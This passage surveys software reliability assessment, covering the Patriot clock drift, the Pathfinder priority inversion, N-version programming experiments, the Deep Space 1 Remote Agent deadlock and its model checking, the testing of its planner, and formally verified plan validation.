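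### Test hours that miss a timing failure

Many planners receive few requests, which reduces the number of tests they need, but testing can still take centuries if each test is slow. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would wait for the first failure of a system that just meets their reliability target, if each test takes a tenth of a second. The wait is more than a million years for a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second, and 1.32 years for a system that handles one input a day. They warned that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone must also check each answer. A planner that takes a minute per request would need about 790 years of testing, or under ten months with 1,000 computers working in parallel.

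Running enough tests may therefore be practical for a planner that is rarely used. Making those tests resemble real use is harder, especially for timing failures. A simulator that converts search steps into minutes at a fixed rate omits everything else that might delay the program. Two failures in the 1990s, neither in a planner, show how ordinary tests can miss timing faults.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the system's clock. After the radar detected an object, the computer calculated the area of sky, called the range gate, in which to look for it next. The calculation used the time since the system had started, which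 the computer counted in tenths of a second and then converted to a less precise form with 24 bits. The conversion error grew in proportion to the running time:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

At about 20 hours the target fell outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

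If a tester had run the system 1,000 times for an hour each, restarting it between runs, every run would have passed, because a restart sets the clock back to zero. The 3/n rule would then support a failure rate below 3 in 1,000 per hour, which implies at least a 0.74 probability of running for 100 hours without failure. Yet the system was certain to lose its targets long before 100 hours. The rule assumes that the risk of failure is the same in every hour, but here the risk grew with the time since the last restart. Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure probability changes with time needs even more testing, because the tester must sample every stage of the mission.

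The designers expected the Patriot to operate for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft flying at less than half the speed of a Scud. Data from Israel showed the drift two weeks before the attack. According to GAO, Army officials corrected the software but did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. They warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number, because they assumed that nobody would run a battery for that long. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have corrected the error for several hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

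Mars Pathfinder, a NASA lander that reached Mars in July 1997, had a fault caused by how its tasks shared a processor. Reeves, who led the lander's software team, describes the fault in *What really happened on Mars* (1997). A high-priority task distributed data from the instruments, and a low-priority task handled the weather readings. Both needed the same lock, a marker that only one task can hold at a time. Sometimes medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task while it held the lock. The weather task then could not run to release the lock, so the high-priority task had to wait while the medium-priority tasks ran. Programmers call this priority inversion.

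A third task checked eight times a second whether the data task had finished. If it had not, the third task treated this as a missed hard deadline and reset the computer. Reeves describes this check by another task, although many accounts attribute the reset to a watchdog timer. The reset worked well as a fallback because the lander kept the data it had already collected and lost only the rest of that day's activities.

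The fault appeared only under heavy load. Before launch, the team had tested only up to the highest data rates it expected, but the rates on Mars were higher. The engineers had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it, and they gave it low priority because they knew the lander could survive a reset. After the failures on Mars, they repeated the same activities in the laboratory with a recording tool running, and the fault appeared in less than 18 hours. They fixed it with priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task that holds a lock the priority of the most important task waiting for it. Test hours under heavy load were more useful for finding this fault than hours under light load, but a total of test hours does not show the difference.

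### Why redundant versions do not multiply reliability

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining ordinary parts. Suppose three computers each fail once in a million operations, independently of one another, and the system uses the majority answer. The system fails only when at least two computers fail on the same operation. The probability of this is about 3p², where p is each computer's failure probability, or 3 in a trillion. N-version programming applies this idea to software. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and a voting program selects the majority answer.

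The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and there are reasons to expect that versions written to the same specification will not. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the others. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but they actually do so once in 10,000, because the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason why even versions developed separately tend to fail together. The same reason would apply to planners, since a map with a huge number of possible routes slows most search methods.

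*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification. The program read up to 100 simulated radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

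The 27 versions were individually good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one version, and the shared ones were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others, checking whether three points lay on a line, handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Students at both universities made these mistakes, so contact between classmates does not explain them.

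Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program and did not reject N-version programming, but its advocates attacked the experiment, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes them at length. The critics objected that the program was small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that students had written it as classwork without a disciplined method. They pointed to their own study of six versions in six languages, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

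The reply is convincing on the main point. Independence concerns failures on the same input, and different faults can cause those, so counting identical faults cannot show whether failures are independent. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the six-language study had tested for independence. A NASA project with 20 versions from four universities did test for it, using a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected independence. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would not greatly reduce correlated failures. The critics' objection about scale is harder to dismiss, because all of these programs were small and mostly written by students, and results for large industrial systems might differ in either direction.

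Voting still helped in the 1986 data. Groups of three versions failed at an average rate of 40 in a million, about 17 times less often than single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, also find clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability to some extent. An engineer can reasonably use several versions to make a system more reliable, but cannot calculate the improvement by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

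A longer experiment cannot establish independence at the level that aircraft need either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. If the versions were independent, joint failures would be hundreds of times rarer. But a tester who watched them for 100 years would most likely see no joint failures, conclude that the versions were independent, and greatly overstate the system's reliability.

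Cost used to limit interest in the method, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have changed this, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from a single specification. Versions from the same model may well share misconceptions, as the students' programs did, so anyone who relies on a vote among them should measure how often they fail on the same inputs.

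### Claims that testing can support

The simplest response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A demand is an occasion when the software must act, such as an emergency shutdown. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a large but possible test. Separate safety mechanisms must then provide the rest of the reliability the plant needs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can usefully measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

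Civil aviation's software guidelines ask for good development practice and documentation instead of setting a numerical failure rate, on the grounds that the available methods could not establish a rate with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini object that civil aviation still requires a very low failure probability but now accepts evidence that cannot demonstrate it.

Assessors can also combine test results with prior evidence through conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao used in their work on correlated tests. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence justifies and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a program is free of faults and has no opinion about how often it fails if it does have faults. After 10,000 failure-free tests, the chance that the next test fails is about 1 in 250,000 under the least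 favourable assumption. An assessor with no prior evidence would put it at about 1 in 10,000.

The first step of this argument does not hold for a heuristic planner. Because the planner has intrinsic faults, there are no grounds for a 90 per cent belief that it never fails. That belief is plausible only for a much simpler system.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) built a two-part design on this difference. Channel A is complex and does the full job, and channel B is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in service. The system is safe if either channel responds correctly. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, the assessor can assume the worst, that B fails whenever A does. Therefore

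P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

This multiplication avoids the problem that Knight and Leveson found. Two versions can fail together on hard inputs because each version's success depends on the input, but whether B is perfect is the same for every input. If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most about once in a million demands, and showing this does not require 3 million tests.

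The figure for B is the weak point. Justifying one chance in 100 from a track record alone would require 98 perfect programs in a row, by the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula. A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs can contain mistakes and, like model checking, cover only a formal description. In a real-time system, B's designers must also bound its worst-case execution time.

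The assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be connected. If the specification gives the wrong closing time for the lift door, a planner and a simple safety channel built from it can both be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by including a probability C that both channels are completely unfit, which makes the bound C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect). If C is only 1 in 1,000, the bound rises from one failure in a million demands to about one in 1,000. Further testing of A would barely change it, so measuring the door's closing time would be a better use of the effort.

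The design also needs a simple, safe response, such as shutting down a reactor. Runtime monitors in vehicles follow a similar pattern, but a monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby treat such false alarms as a separate kind of failure with its own probability, because even a perfect channel A cannot prevent them. For example, the hospital robot's monitor could create a danger by mistakenly stopping the robot on the threshold of the lift.

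## The Remote Agent's deadlock in space, 1999

In May 1999 the Remote Agent, the software that planned and carried out activities on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, suffered a fault related to Mars Pathfinder's. Two years earlier, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of the software with a model checker and found an error with the same cause. The flight error was in a part the team had not checked, and ordinary testing had missed it.

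### A planner in charge of a spacecraft

NASA launched Deep Space 1 on 24 October 1998 to test 12 new technologies, including an ion engine and the Remote Agent, a program that could run the spacecraft without step-by-step instructions. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands, but they gave the Remote Agent goals, such as spending an hour a day on navigation and running the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

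The Remote Agent had three main parts, which Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) describe in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*. The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. The executive broke each task into commands, ran many tasks at once and reacted when one failed. A diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft, identified the failed component and suggested a repair. If no repair worked, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan from the planner.

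The designers had in mind missions with hard deadlines, such as Cassini, which had to enter orbit around Saturn within a fixed time while the planet blocked all contact with Earth. The Deep Space 1 experiment was much safer, because a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could switch the Remote Agent off. A small program in the ordinary flight software relayed every message between the agent and the rest of the spacecraft. On that command, it cut off these messages and then stopped the agent. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues write in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this arrangement was important in convincing the mission's managers that controllers could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

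### The 1997 check

The executive's concurrent tasks shared data, so its behaviour depended on the order in which they ran. Two tasks of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three such tasks in about 5.6 trillion. A test run tries one order, which the tester usually cannot control. Lowry, Havelund and Penix (1997) argued in *Verification and validation of AI systems that control deep-space spacecraft* that such software raised problems that the testing methods for conventional spacecraft could not handle, and proposed model checking for the executive.

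A model checker can cover every order in which the tasks' steps can run without running each one, because many orders pass through the same states. The checker records each state it visits and does not explore it again. Two tasks of 10 steps each have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, and three have 1,331. Shared variables multiply the number of states, however, so the model has to be small.

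In April and May 1997 the Ames team applied SPIN, a model checker for concurrent programs, to the part of the executive that prevented tasks from interfering with one another. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe the work in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A task often needed some condition to hold while it ran, such as the camera being on. The task entered a lock on that condition in a shared table to stop other tasks from switching the camera off. A separate database recorded which conditions currently held on the spacecraft. A background task, the daemon, slept until the table or the database changed. It then compared them and, if a locked condition no longer held, interrupted the tasks that depended on it.

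The team checked two properties:

- **Release:** a task gives up all its locks before it ends. Otherwise a finished task could prevent others from using the camera.
- **Abort:** if a locked condition stops holding, every task that relies on it eventually ends, either by itself or because the daemon stops it.

For the release property, the team added a test at the end of each task in the model. The abort property concerns what happens over time, so the team wrote it in temporal logic, which adds "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic:

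□(broken → ◇informed).

The square means "always" and the diamond "eventually", so the formula requires that whenever a condition breaks, the dependent tasks are eventually notified and stop. SPIN searches for an endless run that violates this formula, in which a condition breaks and the dependent tasks are never notified.

The executive was written in Lisp, but SPIN accepts only models in its own language, Promela, so the team rewrote about 3,000 lines of Lisp by hand as a 500-line model. They kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details and allowed only a few tasks and conditions. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and the checking took about a week. SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, in 20 seconds or less.

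The check revealed five errors. One violated the release property because the daemon could interrupt a task just before it released a lock, so the task ended and the lock remained. The programmers had protected all the code around this step against interruption, but not the step itself. Three others violated the abort property. The fifth was only an inefficiency that made some code run twice. According to Havelund and colleagues, the Remote Agent's programmers thought they would probably not have found these errors without the check.

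### Control of the spacecraft, and its loss

The mission team had planned a 12-hour trial before any longer experiment. After losing a week of preparation to an unrelated problem on 6 May, the team skipped the trial and went straight to a two-day scenario. At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, a message from the spacecraft confirmed that the Remote Agent had taken control. The agent made a plan and replanned when the team simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. It then photographed asteroids and started the ion engine.

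At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team saw that the agent had not turned the engine off as planned. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the spacecraft and the rest of the agent were healthy. The team collected information using the executive's low-level commands, which still worked, and then ended the experiment. By then the agent had met about 70 per cent of its objectives.

The Deep Space 1 team had hours to respond because nothing on the mission depended on stopping the engine at an exact moment. During a manoeuvre like Cassini's, with no contact with Earth, the same fault could have led to the loss of the spacecraft. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this would be a deadline violation caused by a bug, since the planning method was sound and the plan was ready.

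By late afternoon the team had traced the fault to a race condition in the executive, and they soon wrote a patch. Overnight, in about 10 hours, they designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and tested it with the patch. On Wednesday the mission's managers accepted the scenario but declined the patch. The scenario ran on Friday 21 May and met the remaining 30 per cent of the objectives.

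In a separate fault during Friday's run, a message about the state of the ion engine never reached the Remote Agent, which relied on outdated information and stopped the engine's start-up sequence. The mismatch turned out to be harmless. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, say that repeating such messages regularly would have avoided the problem, but that the team had considered this outside the scope of the experiment.

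### Why the mission declined the patch

The managers had two reasons: nobody had tested the patch enough, and the fault seemed very unlikely to return within six hours.

The project had the same concern about earlier fixes. Since January 1999, a board had weighed each proposed change against the risk of flying code that the team had not fully retested. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. Retesting was slow because one of the most realistic test systems could run only 10 tests in four weeks. When the board rejected a fix, the team tried to keep the spacecraft out of situations that would trigger the bug.

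The estimate that the fault was unlikely to return had weaker support. It was based on ground tests in which the fault had never appeared, and these had proved a poor guide when the fault appeared after about 20 hours in space. A single failure is not enough to establish the true rate, but if the executive failed once every 20 hours on average, the chance of another failure in six hours would be about one in four.

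Declining the patch was still reasonable, because a second failure would have done little harm. The team had prepared a procedure that would meet most of the objectives even if the executive stopped again, and controllers could switch the agent off. An untested patch might have failed in a way the team had no procedure for.

### How an event goes missing

The fault involved two tasks in the executive, A and B, that took turns waking each other with signals called events. A waited for event 1 and signaled event 2, while B waited for event 2 and signaled event 1. Each event had a counter that rose by one with every signal.

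A repeats three steps:

1. It compares the counter of event 1 with the value it saved earlier.
2. If the two are equal, no new event has arrived, so A goes to sleep until the next signal. If they differ, A continues without sleeping.
3. It saves the new value and signals event 2.

The counter is necessary because a signal wakes only tasks that are already asleep. If event 1 arrives while A is busy, A can still notice it at the next comparison. But an event can also arrive after the comparison and before A falls asleep:

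| Moment | Task A | Task B | Counter of event 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares its saved value, 5, with the counter and finds no new event | Waits for its turn on the processor | 5 |
| 2 | Loses the processor just before it goes to sleep | Signals event 1, but A is not asleep, so the signal wakes nobody | 6 |
| 3 | Waits for its turn on the processor | Finds no new event 2 and goes to sleep | 6 |
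| 4 | Resumes where it left off and goes to sleep | Sleeps | 6 |

A will now sleep until event 1, which only B can signal, and B will sleep until event 2, which only A can signal. Neither task can run again, which programmers call a deadlock. It happens because the program relies on state that is only a few instructions old but already out of date.

The remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. If the comparison and the decision to sleep are in one critical section, B's signal cannot arrive between them. If the signal arrives earlier, A reads 6 instead of 5 and continues, and if it arrives later, it wakes A. The section has to end when A falls asleep, because otherwise B could never send the signal.

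The daemon that the team checked in 1997 had the same gap. It could find the table and the database consistent, find the counters unchanged, and go to sleep. If a condition was violated between the last check and the sleep, the daemon would miss it. Havelund and colleagues recommended a critical section at the time. The error was milder in the daemon, because any later change to the table or the database would wake it and it would detect the problem late. In flight, no later signal could come because the only task that could send one was also asleep.

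### Why testing and the earlier check missed it

The deadlock occurs only if the processor switches tasks within a gap of a few instructions. Suppose the gap lasts 10 microseconds, the tasks exchange signals once a minute, and each signal arrives at a random moment within a given second. Each exchange then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the gap. In 300 hours there are 18,000 exchanges, and the chance that none of them hits the gap is about five in six.

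The real program went through more than 300 hours of system-level testing at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) without a deadlock. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports about 3,000 runs on Earth. By the 3/n rule, that many independent runs without this failure would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 per run, yet the executive deadlocked on its first run in space. This could have been bad luck, or the tests may not have resembled actual use, as the rule requires. Havelund and colleagues point out that the order in which tasks run is highly sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else is running. Repeating a scenario on the same test computer may therefore keep producing the same few orders.

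Most of the tests also ran on simplified simulators. Bernard and colleagues list more than 300 tests on these, repeated for six versions of the software, compared with 10 on a more realistic system and 12 on the two systems that included real flight hardware. Some of the simplified simulators ran several times faster than real time and skipped long idle periods. This was a sensible way to look for mistakes in the agent's models of the spacecraft, the main target of the tests, but it was much less suitable for finding a race condition, because the timing of the tasks differed from that in flight.

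Bernard and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the executive's general-purpose code only as a side effect of testing the models. They recommend formal methods for that code. These methods are expensive, but many missions can use the same code and could share the cost.

The 1997 check did not prevent the deadlock because a programmer wrote the faulty code afterward, in a part of the executive that the check had not covered. The Ames team had wanted to evaluate model checking, and had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole Remote Agent. The team's analysis appeared as a NASA technical report in April 1998, according to a notice on Netlib, an online software archive. Even without further model checking, a reviewer who knew about the daemon's error could have searched the rest of the executive for other places where a task checks a counter and then goes to sleep.

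### The error found again in a weekend

On Friday 21 May, the flight team gave the Ames group the executive's source code and challenged it to find the error with formal methods. The group had no contact with the flight team that week. It knew only that the failure involved an exchange of signals between two processes, and it set itself a deadline of Monday, when the flight team would return.

Some members read the code and extracted about 700 lines that looked suspicious. On Saturday afternoon they passed these to the others, explaining how the code worked but not where they suspected the error. By Sunday morning the second group had written a small model in Java. They converted it into Promela with Java PathFinder, a tool that Ames had developed after the slow manual translation of 1997. SPIN then reported the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

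People on both sides had noticed that the code resembled the daemon's error from 1997, and Havelund and colleagues say that this helped greatly. Human readers found the suspicious lines, and the model checker confirmed that they could fail and showed how. Reducing those lines to a small model took about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks for the model in 1997. Much of the saving came from knowing where to look, and a team checking new software before a flight would not have that knowledge.

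The tool also saved less work than intended, because the group still had to translate the Lisp into Java by hand. *Model Checking Programs* describes a second version of Java PathFinder that works on compiled Java programs without converting them to Promela.

### What the models left out

Both models were simplifications, and nobody had proved that they preserved the errors in the original code. In the real program, for example, the event counter can keep rising, which gives the model checker an unlimited number of states to explore. The weekend team therefore made it count 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. This is risky in general, because if three events arrive between two comparisons, the counter returns to its old value and the model treats them as no event. Such a change can hide real errors or introduce false ones.

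Every error the team found in the 1997 model was also in the Lisp code, so the simplified model produced no false alarms. This does not show that the model kept every error in the code, and Havelund and colleagues accept that their simplifications may have removed some.

They later built a tool that simplifies Java programs more safely. It can replace the counter with a fact that is either true or false, such as "the saved value equals the counter". A new event makes the fact false if it was true. If it was already false, the tool may be unable to work out the new value, so the model checker tries both. The simplified program can therefore do everything the original can, and possibly more. If the checker finds no violation in it, the original Java program has none either, but a reported violation may be a false alarm. The user still has to choose suitable facts, and the guarantee does not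 cover a manual translation from Lisp.

SPIN's models also represented the order of steps but not their duration. The abort property required only that the dependent tasks stop eventually, so a daemon that took an hour to stop them would satisfy it. SPIN could find the deadlock because a deadlock lasts forever, but it could not show that the executive would turn the engine off on time. The 1997 model left out the planner, which took 50 to 90 minutes to produce each plan during the experiment and needed separate tests to check whether it would finish within its time limit.

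## Checking a planner's output and the timing of its plans

Nobody on the ground would read the Remote Agent's plans before the executive carried them out, so the project had to test the planner before the flight. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) explain in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* that the planner could fail by producing a plan that broke a requirement or by producing no plan within its time limit. They call the second a failure to converge.

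The testers would have preferred to prove that the planner's model of the spacecraft permitted only correct plans. They thought they could prove this for some requirements, but that the general problem was almost certainly undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could settle every case. They also could not prove that the planner would converge on a plan in time for every input, because the search space grows exponentially and for some inputs it will always run out of time before finding a plan that exists. The tests therefore had to show that it converged on the most likely inputs and on a high proportion of the rest.

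### A few hundred cases out of billions

Each request to the planner included the goals, the spacecraft's state, a start time and the time needed for turns. The testers described these inputs with 20 parameters and chose 2 to 10 values for each. For parameters with a huge range, such as the start time, an engineer picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, or simply a high, a middle and a low value. The chosen values allow about 30 billion combinations, including some that are impossible.

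To reduce the number, the testers used all-pairs selection, which covers every combination of two parameter values but not every combination of three or more. Suppose the input had only three parameters with two values each. There would be eight combinations, but four cases are enough to include every pair:

| Case | Camera switch | Camera condition | Spacecraft points at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Healthy | Earth |
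| 2 | Off | Faulty | Asteroid |
| 3 | Ready | Healthy | Asteroid |
| 4 | Ready | Faulty | Earth |

These cases reveal any bug that depends on one or two of the values. They miss a bug that appears only when the switch is off, the camera is faulty, and the spacecraft points at Earth. The saving grows with the size of the problem, and a few hundred cases can cover every pair in a system with 80 parameters.

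An all-pairs case differs from a normal mission in several ways at once, which made failures hard to explain. The testers therefore added an "all-values" set, in which each case changed one parameter of a baseline that was known to work. The two sets had 126 and 119 cases, and another 22 tested the interfaces with other software. (Smith and colleagues give the total as 289, although these figures add up to 267.)

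The testers found the following numbers of bugs:

| Kind of bug | Found by all-values cases | Found only by adding all-pairs cases | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |

Changing two parameters at once exposed bugs that single changes had missed: 12 of the 33 known convergence bugs, but only 5 of the 51 known bugs that led to incorrect plans. Smith and colleagues suggest that a planner often runs out of time because several constraints interact. At least one bug depended on three parameters: the time to start the ion engine, the length of a turn and the time until the next navigation window. All-pairs testing missed it, and the team found it by luck while putting the software together. The table counts only known bugs, so it cannot show what share of all bugs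 the tests caught.

### Turning constraints into database queries

A Remote Agent plan consisted of activities and states with start and end times, arranged on parallel timelines for the camera, the power supply and so on. Most of the rules required any plan that contained A to also contain B, with a specified timing relative to A. For example, a plan that contained an exposure also had to contain a "camera ready" state that covered the whole exposure.

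Such a rule is easy to turn into a database query. The checking program loads the plan into a database and searches for exposures that no "camera ready" period covers. If it finds none, the plan passes. According to NASA Tech Briefs (2001), the program automatically translated the planner's constraints into queries and reported how each plan satisfied or broke each constraint.

This check can detect when a planning engine violates its constraints, but not when a constraint is itself wrong, because the same error would be in both the planner and the checker. The testers therefore wrote a second, smaller set of requirements in formal logic and asked spacecraft engineers to review them in English. This would still miss any requirement that everyone forgot and any error in translating between English and logic.

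Computers ran and checked all the cases in about half a working day, but each round of testing took people almost six working weeks. They spent about half of that time updating the cases, because the planner's inputs or interfaces changed with every release. Failures to converge took the longest to diagnose, at eight to ten days a round compared with two or three for incorrect plans, because testers had only a record of the search and no plan in which to locate the error.

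The tests focused on variations of two sets of goals, one for 12 hours and one for six days. Shortly before the experiment, the project replaced the six-day set with a two-day one. Smith and colleagues write that the change exposed no new bugs, but that the tighter schedule made the planner backtrack more often and caused new convergence failures. Both statements can be true if they did not count a slow search as a bug. Under Chen and colleagues' reliability model, the failures would then be deadline violations from an intrinsic fault.

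Once the goals were final, one of the testers looked for start times at which the structure of the plan would change. He found 25 and ran 88 more cases around them, which revealed two more bugs. The results indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of all possible start times. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how often the planner is late, but it applies to only one set of goals.

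The planner showed no faults in flight, but Smith and colleagues say they had no objective measure of its reliability, chiefly because nobody knew how to measure how much of a planner's model a set of tests exercises. In conventional software, programmers can count the lines of code that their tests run. For planners, Smith and colleagues proposed counting the constraints that the plans use, or the ways goals compete for scarce resources such as power. They also estimated that 175 all-pairs cases could cover a much wider range of goals, with three values for each of 140 parameters. But some of those goals could not be achieved together, and recognising every incompatible set is at least as hard as planning.

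### Validators

The Remote Agent's checker worked only with planners built on the same software. A plan validator performs similar checks on plans from any planner that uses a common language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Cesta and colleagues note that the International Planning Competitions, which compare planners on shared problems, have used a validator called VAL since 2002.

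A timed plan lists each action with its start time and duration. The validator updates the state each time something starts or ends, in chronological order. It checks that every action's conditions hold when required, that simultaneous changes do not conflict, and that the final state meets the goal. In one example, a passenger enters a lift between times 2 and 3, and the door begins to close at time 3. If the door instead closed between 1.5 and 2.5, the validator would reject the plan, because the door must stay open until the passenger is inside.

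The check is reliable only if the validator is correct. VAL is a C++ program, and the rules for overlapping actions are complicated and ambiguous in places. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) therefore defines the rules in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proves that the validator it presents follows them. A plan that passes will reach the goal if the model is right and every action takes exactly as long as the plan states.

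A valid plan can still be a poor one. This is hard to detect because testers rarely know the best plan, but they can compare a planner's answers to two related problems, a technique called metamorphic testing. For example, adding a corridor to the hospital robot's map cannot make the fastest route slower. If the planner finds a 12-second route on the old map and a 15-second route on the new one, the second route is not the fastest available. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) applies the technique to agents that act through a physical or simulated body. The technique does not catch a planner that always sends the robot on the slower route past the wards, because its answers are consistent.

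### Searching the model for unsafe plans

A validator examines one plan at a time, whereas a model checker can search a planner's model of the world for any sequence of actions that breaks a safety rule. The model is a sensible place to look for errors because it is new for each application, while the planning engine stays much the same. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005), who organised a meeting on the subject, wrote in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* that experience had shown that most errors were in the models.

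Cesta and colleagues used this method on MrSPOCK, a planner for the European spacecraft Mars Express. They could check, for example, that the spacecraft always transmits to Earth at some point after a scientific observation. MrSPOCK enforced some other rules, such as the gap of two to five orbits between maintenance periods, in its search procedure rather than in its model. Checking the model alone cannot cover those rules, so the team also checked finished plans.

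A model checker may also report unsafe sequences that no planner would return. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) describes a case from earlier work. A spacecraft had to carry out five activities that each produced a block of data, but its memory held only four blocks, and only two activities could free space. The model checker found a sequence that emptied the memory twice before there was anything in it, and then got stuck after the fourth block. A planner would never return that sequence, because it does not reach the goal. An engineer who changed the model to rule it out might also forbid plans that the spacecraft needs.

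Shrinah and Eder solve this by adding the goal to the search. If p is the safety property and g the goal, the model checker looks for a run that satisfies

◇¬p ∧ ◇g,

which means that p is false at some point and the goal is true at some point. They also stop each run when it reaches the goal, since a planner stops there too. If the search finds nothing, no plan for that goal is unsafe, provided that the planner leaves out unnecessary actions. The result covers only one starting state and one goal, so a late change of goals like the one on Deep Space 1 would require a new check.

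### Proofs about the planner itself

Some planners translate a problem into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make the formula true. The formula has a true-or-false variable for every fact and every action at each step, up to a fixed number of steps. For the hospital robot, one part of the formula might require that if the robot drives from junction A to the lift at step 1, it is at A at step 1 and at the lift at step 2. Another part requires that the robot's position changes only if an action changes it, because otherwise the solver could put the robot in the lift without any action moving it there.

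In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2021) used Isabelle/HOL to verify a program that translates planning problems into formulas for a SAT solver. They proved that the formula has a solution if a plan exists within the given number of steps, and that any solution the program decodes gives a valid plan. The proof does not cover the code that reads the input file, and a fully verified planner also needs a verified SAT solver. The formula limits the number of steps but does not include their durations, so a plan with few steps might still take a robot too long to carry out.

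Verification made the translator less efficient. It was about ten times slower than Madagascar, a leading SAT-based planner, and often ran out of its 4 gigabytes of memory. On a set of delivery problems, the solver found plans from 986 of Madagascar's formulas but from only 358 of the verified translator's. When the verified translator finished, however, the solver needed significantly less time for its formulas than for Madagascar's.

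The comparison also exposed a bug in Madagascar, which produced a formula with no solution in at least 24 cases where a plan of the required length existed. A validator cannot catch this kind of error because there is no plan to validate. In a system with a fallback action, the error might make the robot give up on a lift it could have reached.

An answer of "no plan exists" is much harder to check than a plan, because the evidence for it has to account for every possible course of action. In the worst case, the length of that evidence grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, produce such evidence for problems with durations and overlapping actions. Their system works in three steps:

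1. A translator, which they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, turns the problem into a set of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks.
2. An ordinary model checker searches for a way to the goal. If there is none, it produces a certificate to support that answer.
3. A separate program, also proved correct, checks the certificate.

The model checker can be fast and complicated because the final step catches its errors. The guarantee applies to the problem as written, and the method does not cover some features of PDDL, such as continuously changing quantities.

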